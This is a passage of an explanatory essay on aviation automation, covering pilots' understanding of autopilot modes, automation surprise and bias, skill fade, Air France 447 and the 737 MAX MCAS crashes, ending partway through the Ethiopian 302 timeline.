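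"I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said after the experiment. Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots get by with a few modes they know well, so they rarely discover what they don't understand. Such gaps weaken the case for relying on pilots to catch bad outputs. The experiment was small, though, and used volunteers on one aircraft type.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested a larger group in writing in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They described five events in which automation had worked properly but still surprised the crew, and asked airline pilots to explain them. They got usable answers from 178 pilots, each of whom had read about three of the events.

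| What happened | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the beam marking the runway's centreline | It met the beam too sharply to turn in time | 83% |
| The crew selected a lower altitude just before levelling off, and the aircraft kept climbing | The automation was already capturing the old altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
| The autopilot ignored a turn selected just after takeoff | It does not accept turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
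| The aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the aircraft kept its last heading | 29% |
| The aircraft missed altitude limits on a programmed descent | Its height, speed and position made them unachievable, and the computer does not always warn of this | 21% |

Pilots did best on the overshot beam, a problem they could also meet when flying by hand. They did worst when the explanation depended on calculations that the computer doesn't display. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted their scores. Experience may have mattered in the earlier survey because it asked pilots to rate their own understanding of the automation. Pilots in this study were also confident, with fewer than 5 per cent saying they knew only a small amount about it. When they rated the reliability of everything from the hydraulics to the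 flight management computer, they put the crew last.

Explaining a printed paragraph is a different task from noticing a problem in flight. A pilot who can't say why an aircraft missed an altitude limit may still see that it is too high if they are looking at the altitude, and seeing this is enough for a reasonableness judgement.

### Where pilots look

In a study published in 2007, Sarter and two colleagues tracked the eyes of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots. Each pilot flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with events that challenged their grasp of the automation. The researchers also recorded the pilots' actions and tested their understanding of the modes. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the automation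 made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the flight.

This is not an unreasonable way to fly, because altitude and speed show what the aircraft is doing in any mode. The disadvantage is that pilots may notice a problem later. A mode display can warn them as soon as the automation stops controlling the speed, but the airspeed indicator gives no warning until the speed has begun to fall.

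Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 study as evidence that people can look at an indication without becoming aware of it, and notes that they can also be aware of information they have not looked at directly. Another limitation is that most experiments have tested the pilot flying. Jarvis (2017) points out in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that very little research has examined the pilot whose job is to monitor.

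Olson reviews research showing that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the indications they expect to change, instead of scanning everything. For example, some flight management computers delete all the altitude limits on a descent when the crew enter a new runway, because the old limits may no longer apply. Pilots who don't expect the deletion often don't look for it.

Pilots may also fail to check a warning against other evidence. In a 1998 experiment by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots each flew a simulator alone. A warning message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. All the pilots shut the engine down, although they said in a questionnaire that such a message would not be enough evidence by itself. Many remembered seeing a confirming sign that had never appeared.

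This result is worrying for the argument that people will notice false outputs, but the test was hard. An engine fire is plausible, unlike a height of minus 8 feet in mid-air. Waiting for more evidence can also be dangerous, while most airliners can fly safely with one engine shut down. This tendency to miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag, or to follow the aid when it is wrong, is called *automation bias*. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a review which found that experts are also prone to it and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

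### How often automation surprises pilots

In a Dutch survey reported in *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" They collected 200 questionnaires and estimated that each pilot had about three automation surprises a year. Ninety per cent of the surprises described did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude, and only one damaged it. From these figures, they expected each pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

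Researcher Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots found a similar rate, an average of two mode-confusion events per pilot each year, according to Avi-Go's news summary *Automation Surprise*. Both figures are almost certainly too low, because pilots can't report confusion they never noticed.

De Boer and Dekker used their data to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first is complacency, in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it. If so, a surprise should sharply reduce their trust, and a warning or a colleague should often alert them to the problem. The second is that pilots interpret what they see according to what they expect, until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. On this view, they can notice the problem unaided, their trust need not fall, and the main cause is poor knowledge of how the automation behaves in that situation.

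The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. If the problem is complacency, airlines should get pilots to check more. If the problem is poor knowledge, they should teach pilots how the automation works and let them practise making sense of confusing situations.

The researchers concluded that their data favoured the second explanation. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said their trust had not changed, and 89 per cent of those who answered the question about discovery said they had noticed the problem themselves. The trust figure is decent evidence, although pilots who already expected occasional surprises would have had little trust to lose. The discovery figure is much weaker evidence, because people asked to recall a moment when they exclaimed in surprise will mostly describe cases they noticed.

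The evidence on causes is weaker still. In 63 per cent of the 180 surprises, pilots blamed a system malfunction, which the researchers counted as poor understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable. Some of the malfunctions must have been real. Pilots mentioned too much trust 38 times, or in 21 per cent of the surprises. The researchers report only 12 per cent because they divided by all 315 reasons given. If their 19 per cent for poor knowledge is a share of surprises, as the 63 per cent is, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than poor knowledge.

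Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 reports of automation surprises that airline crews had sent to NASA's confidential reporting system in 2012. In 64 per cent of them, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises happened on arrival or approach, when controllers often change a crew's instructions.

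Air traffic controllers noticed the problem before the pilots did, or at the same time, in 20 per cent of all cases and 69 per cent of those in which the aircraft strayed off course. In the Dutch survey, controllers discovered none of the problems. The difference probably comes from the samples, since pilots have good reason to file a report when a controller has caught them off course. Avi-Go describes a Thai Airways Boeing 777 that descended too low on approach to Melbourne in 2011. A controller noticed and told the crew to go around, but they took about a minute to start climbing.

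### How far a surprise is from an accident

The Dutch pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, or about 336 a year. Three surprises a year is about one in 112 flights, or some 9,000 per million flights. Olson put the accident rate in 2001 at fewer than two per million departures. Even if automation surprises had caused every one of those accidents, fewer than one surprise in 4,000 would have led to an accident. These figures come from different countries and decades, but the calculation would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion that surprises rarely lead to accidents.

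Most surprises would have been harmless even if nobody had reacted, so frequent confusion doesn't imply frequent accidents or show that pilots prevented them. Surveys of these mostly harmless events provide little evidence about *d*, the share of dangerous failures that crews correct, which the break-even calculation uses.

Avi-Go reports that a 2013 FAA review found automation surprise in 23 per cent of the accidents it examined. This figure is easy to misread as the share of surprises that end in an accident.

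A surprise is also poor evidence that the automation is faulty. Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger in 213 of their cases. Human errors in operating the automation were involved in 66 per cent of these, while the automation or another aircraft system was apparently responsible in 24 per cent. In about half of the cases that began with a pilot's action, the crew had been trying to follow an air traffic control instruction.

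Overriding the automation could still be right even when it is doing what the crew asked, for example if they have typed the wrong waypoint and need to stop the turn. Among the 200 reported cases in which the researchers could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, 45 per cent ended with a pilot flying by hand. In the rest, the crew used some form of automation to recover. Choosing a simpler mode can correct the problem while the autopilot keeps the aircraft steady.

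Bad outcomes are rare but can be catastrophic, as at Nagoya in 1994. The copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged the go-around mode on approach, and the autopilot began trimming the nose up while the pilots tried to continue descending. According to Olson, the design then did not let them override the autopilot by pushing against it. The pilots did not work out what the autopilot was doing, and the aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. They had reason to overrule the automation, but they needed to know which mode it was in to do so effectively.

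### Skills that fade

Pilots who take over need to know where they are and what the aircraft should be doing, as well as how to move the controls. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested these skills separately by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control remained mostly good, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

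This finding is more troubling for the argument than a few clumsy landings would be, because a pilot recognises an instrument failure by judging whether the display is reasonable, and that requires an expectation to compare it with. A pilot who often plans descents without the computer knows that a normal one takes about 3 nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, or nearly 90 miles from 29,000 feet. If the aircraft is still level with 70 miles to go, that pilot can tell that something is wrong. A pilot who has stopped doing this sum has to rely on the computer to time the descent.

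The study tested pilots once and did not follow them as their habits changed, so it can't prove that automation caused the weakness. Pilots who stayed mentally involved while the automation flew seemed to keep more of these skills, which suggests that pilots can sometimes practice without disconnecting the autopilot.

Training can also be too predictable. In 2013, Casner and other colleagues reported on 18 airline pilots who faced familiar emergencies in a 747 simulator, including stalls and engine failures on takeoff. The pilots responded well and in much the same way when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were slower and varied much more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Similarly, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found in 2017 that 20 airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less faithfully when the stall came without warning. Pilots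 in a simulator know that something may go wrong, so these experiments probably understate the effect of surprise on an ordinary flight.

A better automated checker can also reduce the incentive to keep such skills. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for people to practise finding errors while an automated checker does most of the checking. As the checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors, so the organisation buys less practice. In their illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works. When the checker fails, an organisation that had the better one detects only 21.5 per cent of errors at first, compared with 75 per cent for an organisation that had the worse one.

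The numbers are invented, and the paper is mainly about organisations that use AI to check work such as software. But the argument applies to airlines, which also have to pay for practice that seems less necessary as automation improves. It also shows why training after a failure is too late. If skill fades by 10 per cent a month and new training takes four months to have any effect, the existing skill has to survive three rounds of loss before help arrives. To have one unit left at that point, an airline must start with

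1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 units

The model fits a failure that everyone knows about, such as a flight computer that shuts down. False data marked valid are harder to handle, because the crew don't know they need to use their own skills. Gan and Gan do propose tests that would expose such unannounced failures by measuring how many errors people catch with and without the checker.

Existing rules on practice mostly concern handling. An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots that gives some support to such rules. In it, recent practice predicted performance on a hand-flown approach better than total experience did. But a pilot can make three good landings without having to judge whether a number on a display is wrong.

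### Better displays and better training

If pilots miss mode changes because the display is bad, designers can improve it. In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

In 1998, Michael Feary and colleagues tested a mode display that described what the aircraft was doing, such as descending to a particular altitude. A conventional display names the control mode, and the pilot has to remember what that mode does. One group of airline pilots flew a simulated trip without extra preparation, a second group was first trained in the logic of the vertical modes, and a third had the same training and the new display. The trained pilots did better than the first group, and those who also had the new display did better still. Nobody used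 the new display without the training, so the experiment can't show how well it would work alone.

This is good evidence that some mode confusion comes from faults in design and teaching rather than a fixed limit of human attention. However, a clearer display can show a pilot that the automation is cutting the power to land, but not that the height reading that triggered this is false. To detect that, he would need to see which altimeter the automatic thrust was using, or compare the height with another instrument.

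Less predictable training seems to help too. In 2018 Landman and colleagues had two groups of ten pilots practise handling aircraft that were hard to control. One group faced the problems in a predictable order, while the other faced varied problems without knowing what was coming. When both groups later faced an unexpected problem, the pilots with the varied training applied what they had learned more often. The groups were small, and because the researchers tested them soon after training, it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

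In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a literature review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) recommend displays that show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. They also favour adaptive automation, which would do more of the work when a pilot seemed overloaded and less when the pilot seemed disengaged. This could keep pilots involved on a quiet flight and help them on a busy approach. But the automation would also make changes that no pilot had commanded, often at the busiest moments, and such changes are a known source of confusion.

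## Air France 447: control handed back without warning

Automation can also surprise a crew by switching itself off. On the night of 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The computers detected the problem and disconnected the autopilot, leaving two copilots to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people aboard.

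The computers on Air France 447 rejected false data, as Airbus intended, whereas those on Qantas 72 and Turkish 1951 had accepted false data as valid. The copilots then had full authority over an aircraft with working engines and controls, but it stalled in less than a minute.

### Why the autopilot disconnected

A Pitot probe is a small tube that faces into the oncoming air. The computers work out the airspeed by comparing the pressure inside the tube with the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, each with a heater. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains that at high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can get rid of them. The measured pressure and the calculated speed then drop, usually for a minute or two until the ice clears.

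The flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds, but on Flight 447 two probes iced up within about a second of each other, so the median could have been false. For this case, Airbus had provided another check, which switches the flight controls to a backup mode if the median falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This seems to have happened at 02:10:05 (all times are UTC). The third probe iced up about two seconds later.

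The autopilot disconnected at the same moment. The automatic thrust disconnected a few seconds later, leaving the engines at their last setting. The backup mode, called *alternate law*, has fewer protections. Normally an A330 pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling, because there is a hard limit on angle of attack. Alternate law has no such limit, only a stall warning. On this flight the stick also moved the ailerons directly, instead of commanding a rate of roll.

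The crew's central screen had room for seven lines of messages, which listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of automatic thrust. No message that the airspeeds disagreed appeared in the first minute. The faulty speed readings also affected the displayed altitude, because the computers use speed to correct the pressure reading. According to the BEA, the main displays would have shown a drop of 300 to 350 feet although the aircraft had not descended. A pilot who believed this reading might well have raised the nose a little.

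### From cruise to stall

The captain had left the cockpit for his rest break about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The copilot on the left was 37 and had 4,479.

| Time | Altitude (feet) | Angle of attack | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 | – | The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot flying pulls the stick back and to the left |
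| 02:10:16 | – | – | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and the nose rises to 11 degrees |
| 02:10:36 | about 37,000 | – | The left display again shows the correct speed, 223 knots |
| 02:10:49 | – | just under 5° | The pilot flying has lowered the nose to about 6 degrees |
| 02:10:51 | 37,500 | about 6° | A continuous stall warning begins, and he selects full power and raises the nose |
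| about 02:11:06 | – | rising | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| soon after | 38,000 | 16° | The aircraft reaches its highest point |
| 02:11:37 | – | – | The other copilot takes control, but the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| about 02:11:42 | – | – | The captain returns |
| 02:11:45 | about 35,000 | over 40° | The stall warning stops |
| about 02:12:17 | – | falling | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the warning comes back |
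| 02:13:32 | about 10,000 | over 35° | He says they are about to reach 10,000 feet |
| about 02:13:47 | – | over 35° | Both copilots move their sticks at the same time |
| 02:14:28 | 0 | – | The aircraft hits the sea, nose up, falling at 10,900 feet per minute |

The false airspeeds that set off the emergency lasted about a minute. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds and recovered before the continuous stall warning began. The stall itself caused the speeds to disappear again at about 02:11:45.

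The BEA also simulated the first 54 seconds without any input from the pilot flying. The aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. So somebody had to keep the wings level, but the pilot's inputs caused almost all of the climb. The automatic trim then made matters worse by following those inputs, moving the horizontal tail from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The tail stayed there until the end of the flight.

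Pilots of the A330 had no display of angle of attack, which is roughly the pitch of the nose minus the slope of the flight path. If the nose is 15 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft is falling along a path 25 degrees below it, the angle is

15° − (−25°) = 40°

The crew could see that the nose was up and that the altitude was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. For part of the descent, the engines were also close to full power. An aircraft that is flying properly can't do all of that at once, so the crew could have worked out that something was wrong with how it was flying, even without airspeed readings. None of the three pilots did so in time, if at all.

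### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

An angle-of-attack vane needs enough airflow to line up properly, so its readings can be wrong at very low speed. To prevent spurious warnings, Airbus had the computers treat the angles as invalid, and so silence the stall warning, when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. But in a deep stall the air comes from well below the nose, so the forward-facing Pitot probes measure too low a speed. On Flight 447, the computers therefore rejected angles that were alarmingly high but, as far as anyone can tell, roughly right, whereas in the Qantas fault they had accepted wrong ones.

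| What the pilot does in the deep stall | Measured speed | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the nose up | Below 60 knots | Over 40°, treated as invalid | Silent |
| Lowers the nose | Above 60 knots | Still over 35°, now valid | Sounds |
| Raises the nose again | Below 60 knots | Treated as invalid | Stops |

This table simplifies what happened, but the second row matches the recording. About half a minute after the warning had stopped, the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the warning sounded again. To someone who didn't know about the 60-knot rule, lowering the nose would have seemed to be causing the stall. The warning threshold at low speed was around 10 degrees, so to recover properly he would have had to keep pushing, with the warning sounding, while the angle of attack came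 down by 25 degrees or more.

The captain was in a particularly bad position to work this out because he came back just as the warning stopped, after it had sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The trap could not have caused the stall, however, because the warning worked for those 54 seconds and the crew did not recover. It may have spoiled a late chance to recover. The warning came back ten times after 02:11:45, and the BEA linked two of those returns to nose-up inputs by the pilot flying, so he was not simply pushing the nose down each time and giving up when he heard the warning.

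False speed readings had also interfered with the stall warning earlier. The angle of attack that triggers the warning falls as the aircraft flies faster, and in cruise this threshold was only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle. Two short warnings sounded in the first ten seconds. They should have lasted longer, but with all three probes iced up, the computers calculated a very low speed and the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees. The crew could easily have dismissed such brief warnings as part of the same instrument failure.

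### Why the pilot flying kept the nose up

Startle is a plausible explanation for the first seconds. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, more or less from stop to stop, and raised the nose far more than any altitude error called for. Simulator experiments have found that pilots handle even familiar emergencies worse when they are unexpected. But startle fades, and he was still making nose-up inputs minutes later, so startle alone does not explain what he did.

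Lack of practice probably contributed. The BEA report's training records show that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the previous year. The captain had also studied flight at 35,000 feet in a simulator in 1997, and practised a stall at 33,000 feet when he trained on the A300. The records list no comparable high-altitude exercise for either copilot. At that height the margins are narrow, and pilots also learn to fear flying too fast, although this is much less dangerous with modern wings. The engines were at idle by 02:12:02, which would fit a belief that the aircraft was overspeeding, though that belief is inferred from the lever positions.

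The flight director bars, which give the pilot steering cues, may have encouraged him to pull back on the stick. They disappeared when the computers lost the airspeeds, but nobody turned them off, so they came back whenever two speeds agreed. From 02:10:26 they commanded a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. From 02:10:47 until 02:11:40, during nearly all of the continuous stall warning, they commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. A pilot who followed them in a falling aircraft would have pulled back. However, the bars can't explain why the climb started, because they were not commanding one then, and the recorders do not show whether he was looking at them.

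The flight director bars also returned for six seconds at 02:12:52, during one of the nose-up inputs that coincided with a stall warning. The pilot may therefore have seen bars indicating that he should pull back on the stick when the stall warning meant he should push it forward. The BEA's human-factors group wrote that nobody can count on a crew to react correctly if other signals suggest a different action, and this seems to be a clear example.

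The two sidesticks on an Airbus are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Many people blame this design, and the captain might have learned a great deal from seeing a control column held back in front of him. But in the first minute the other copilot didn't need linked controls to see that the aircraft was climbing, and he told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. Later each copilot took control without telling the other, which is poor coordination with any kind of stick, although linked controls would have made it obvious.

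The contributing factors in the BEA's conclusions include startle, a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude, and possibly misleading flight director bars. The BEA also cites weak task-sharing between the copilots. It does not list the unlinked sidesticks, and the view that they contributed is an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

### Crews who lost their airspeed and kept control

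The BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have done the same. The investigators had some evidence from studying 13 other cases in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The airspeeds were wrong continuously for up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds, longer than on Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected in all 13 cases and the stall warning sounded in nine, but none of the 13 crews lost control.

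There was no sign in the recordings or crew reports that any of these crews followed the official procedure, which was to turn off the flight directors and automatic thrust, then set a fixed engine power and pitch (5 degrees nose-up in cruise). Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The crews mostly kept the aircraft at its cruising attitude or descended. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, one of which was 3,500 feet.

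Some of them were also lucky. In two cases an autopilot was back on while the two speeds it relied on agreed but were both wrong. Falsely low speeds could have made it move the controls in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed.

A fourteenth flight resembled Flight 447 more closely. In November 2003 at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. Each time the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. The load factor swung between −0.26 and 1.96 g over four minutes, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The pilots had the same unlinked sticks as those on Flight 447, and sometimes both used them at once.

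Of the 15 crews, 14 kept control, or 93 per cent. This is a rough estimate of *d*, the share of dangerous failures from which crews recover, and is about as high as the estimate for the 737's altimeter fault. But with so few cases, the true share of crews that lose control could be as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The cases are also not a random sample, because the BEA left out several known events for which it lacked information.

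The comparison suggests that crews normally ignored the procedure, but did not normally pull up through a continuous stall warning. It also weakens the case for handing control to people in this situation. The official procedure is to hold a fixed pitch and power setting, which requires no airspeed reading, so software could have done it for a minute while the ice melted. Airbus had designed the computers to detect that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but not to apply the settings it expected pilots to use.

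### New probes, new training and a criminal conviction

After the accident, airlines replaced the airspeed probes on similar aircraft and improved pilot training, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026). Airbus also introduced a stall recovery procedure that begins with lowering the nose. New probes make the failure rarer, which is the more dependable improvement, but fewer crews will then experience it outside a simulator.

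The criminal case has taken much longer. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021, according to a chronology from the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, in the words of Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

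The court's reasons are relevant to what a manufacturer may expect of a crew. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its list of the companies' faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris criticises Airbus for not showing a message in the first seconds to explain the cause of the failure, and for not introducing the stall recovery procedure before the accident. It also says Airbus rated the loss of airspeed as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to act. In the court's view, Air France trained its crews badly for such a failure and did too little with their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. Pascal Weil, who represented Air France, said during the appeal trial that the company had the means to provide high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*.

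News reports quote the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", but the court's own list is more careful. In it, the court finds that each company's faults contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly, and rejects the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash. Those findings are compatible with the BEA's account of the flying, although the BEA's summary of the causes is mostly about what the crew did and failed to do. The BEA was not trying to assign blame, and a crew can make a fatal mistake that better training or a clearer message would have prevented.

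Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal. The appeal will address points of law, not what happened in the cockpit (Khaleej Times, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

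## Boeing 737 MAX: an override that depended on fast diagnosis

Boeing, like Airbus, had to predict how crews would respond when a sensor failed. For the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter one kind of unwanted nose-down movement. Three crews are known to have faced it, two at Lion Air in October 2018 and one at Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. One crew landed safely, but the other two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

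### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. The NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its purpose was to make the MAX handle as the certification rules require, though news reports such as one from Euronews (2019) call it an anti-stall system.

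MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. The stabiliser pivots to keep the aircraft *in trim*, so that it holds its path without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are much smaller than the stabiliser, so a stabiliser at the wrong angle can overpower them even when the pilot pulls hard.

In the original design, MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully up. It used the angle-of-attack reading from one of the aircraft's two vanes and did not compare it with the other vane's reading.

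1. If the angle was above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to about 2.5 degrees.
2. A pilot could stop or reverse this at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
3. If the angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again and could move the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees.
4. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

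The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, so the total could be much larger. The pilot's correction with the trim switches re-armed MCAS. If nobody had touched those switches, MCAS would have acted once and could not have acted again until the angle of attack had fallen.

737 pilots were used to an override on earlier models, where pulling the column back stopped any automatic nose-down trim. Boeing also disabled this override while MCAS was active, because a pilot would normally be pulling back at the high angles of attack where MCAS was meant to act.

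The example below shows how a pilot could respond to every MCAS activation and still lose control of the aircraft. The stabiliser starts at 4.6 units, where one unit is one degree and lower numbers are more nose-down. The recordings from Ethiopian 302 suggest that the pilots' trim switches moved the stabiliser at about 0.2 degrees per second, more slowly than MCAS did. The example assumes that the pilot responds to each activation with two seconds of nose-up trim.

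| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS starts | 4.6 |
| 9 | MCAS stops | 2.1 |
| 12 to 14 | The pilot trims nose-up | 2.5 |
| 19 | MCAS starts again | 2.5 |
| 28 | MCAS stops | 0 |

The stabiliser is now at the nose-down end of its range. The pilot would have had to hold the switch for 2.5 / 0.2 = 12.5 seconds to cancel one full activation. A pilot who interrupted MCAS after three seconds would need only about four seconds of trim to undo it. With the five-second pause, each cycle would take 12 seconds, and the pilot could repeat it as long as he never fell behind.

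### Lion Air, 28 October 2018

Mechanics in Bali had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX with a second-hand one. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, so its readings were about 20 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker started as the nose came up for takeoff and continued for the whole flight, about an hour and a half. The left airspeed and altitude readings were also too low, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both.

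The captain compared the displays with the standby instruments, decided his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. When the flaps came up, MCAS began to move the stabiliser. According to the NTSB, the crew countered several activations with the trim switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used the cutoff switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. For the rest of the flight, the crew trimmed by hand, turning a wheel beside their seats to move the stabiliser through cables.

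The pilots made a successful reasonableness judgement about a system they did not know existed. Reconnecting the motor was also a good test, because it showed that the motor was causing the trouble. But the diagnosis took minutes, and the crew may have had help. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat and, according to press reports in March 2019, told the others to cut off the motor. Having nothing else to do may have helped him see the problem, although the observing pilot on Asiana 214 had also been free to watch.

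After landing, the captain reported that the airspeeds and altitudes had disagreed and that a warning light about control forces had come on. The log did not mention the stick shaker or the cutoff switches. The next crew took over the aircraft with the same bad sensor and without the information they most needed, which was that the previous crew had used the switches.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. The false angle-of-attack reading, the stick shaker and the mismatched speed and altitude readings all returned. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and the captain trimmed against it.

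After MCAS activated a second time, the crew extended the flaps again. This disabled MCAS and stopped the unwanted trim for almost two minutes. The pilots had no way of knowing why the trim had stopped, and they retracted the flaps. MCAS then activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes.

The captain countered each MCAS activation while the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts. MCAS then added nose-down trim faster than he removed it, much as in the example above, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

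This crew had more time than the Ethiopian Airlines crew but never used the cutoff switches. The captain's skill may have helped to hide the fault, because the aircraft flew more or less normally as long as he kept trimming. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure in the same way, by compensating for it.

According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. Euronews sums these up as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

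### Ethiopian Airlines 302

In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA told airlines how a false angle of attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. They instructed crews to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and to leave the stabiliser's trim motor disconnected for the rest of the flight. So when Ethiopian 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard, its crew should have known much more than the Lion Air crews.

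The data below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Times are in seconds from the first MCAS activation, and speeds come from the right-hand side, which was working.

| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser (units) | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −76 | The left angle becomes false and the stick shaker starts | 5.6 | – |
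| −37 | The captain engages the autopilot at the third attempt | 5.6 | – |
| −4 | The autopilot disconnects by itself | 4.6 | – |
| 0 | First MCAS activation | 4.6 | 267 |
| 9 | MCAS stops | 2.1 | – |
| 14 | The captain trims for about 2 seconds | 2.3 | – |
| 22 | Second activation | – | – |
| 28 | The captain trims for 9 seconds | 2.3 at the end | – |
| 38 | The crew disconnect the motor | 2.3 | 332 |
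| 43 | MCAS commands more trim, but the stabiliser does not move | 2.3 | – |
| 81 | The overspeed warning starts | 2.3 | over 340 |
| 107 to 114 | The first officer tries the trim wheel and says it is not working | 2.3 | about 340 |
| 174 | Both pilots say "left alpha vane" | 2.3 | – |
| 191 | The crew have reconnected the motor and trim twice, briefly | 2.3 | 367 |
| 201 | Fourth activation | 2.3, then 1.0 | – |
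| 224 | The recordings end | – | 500 |

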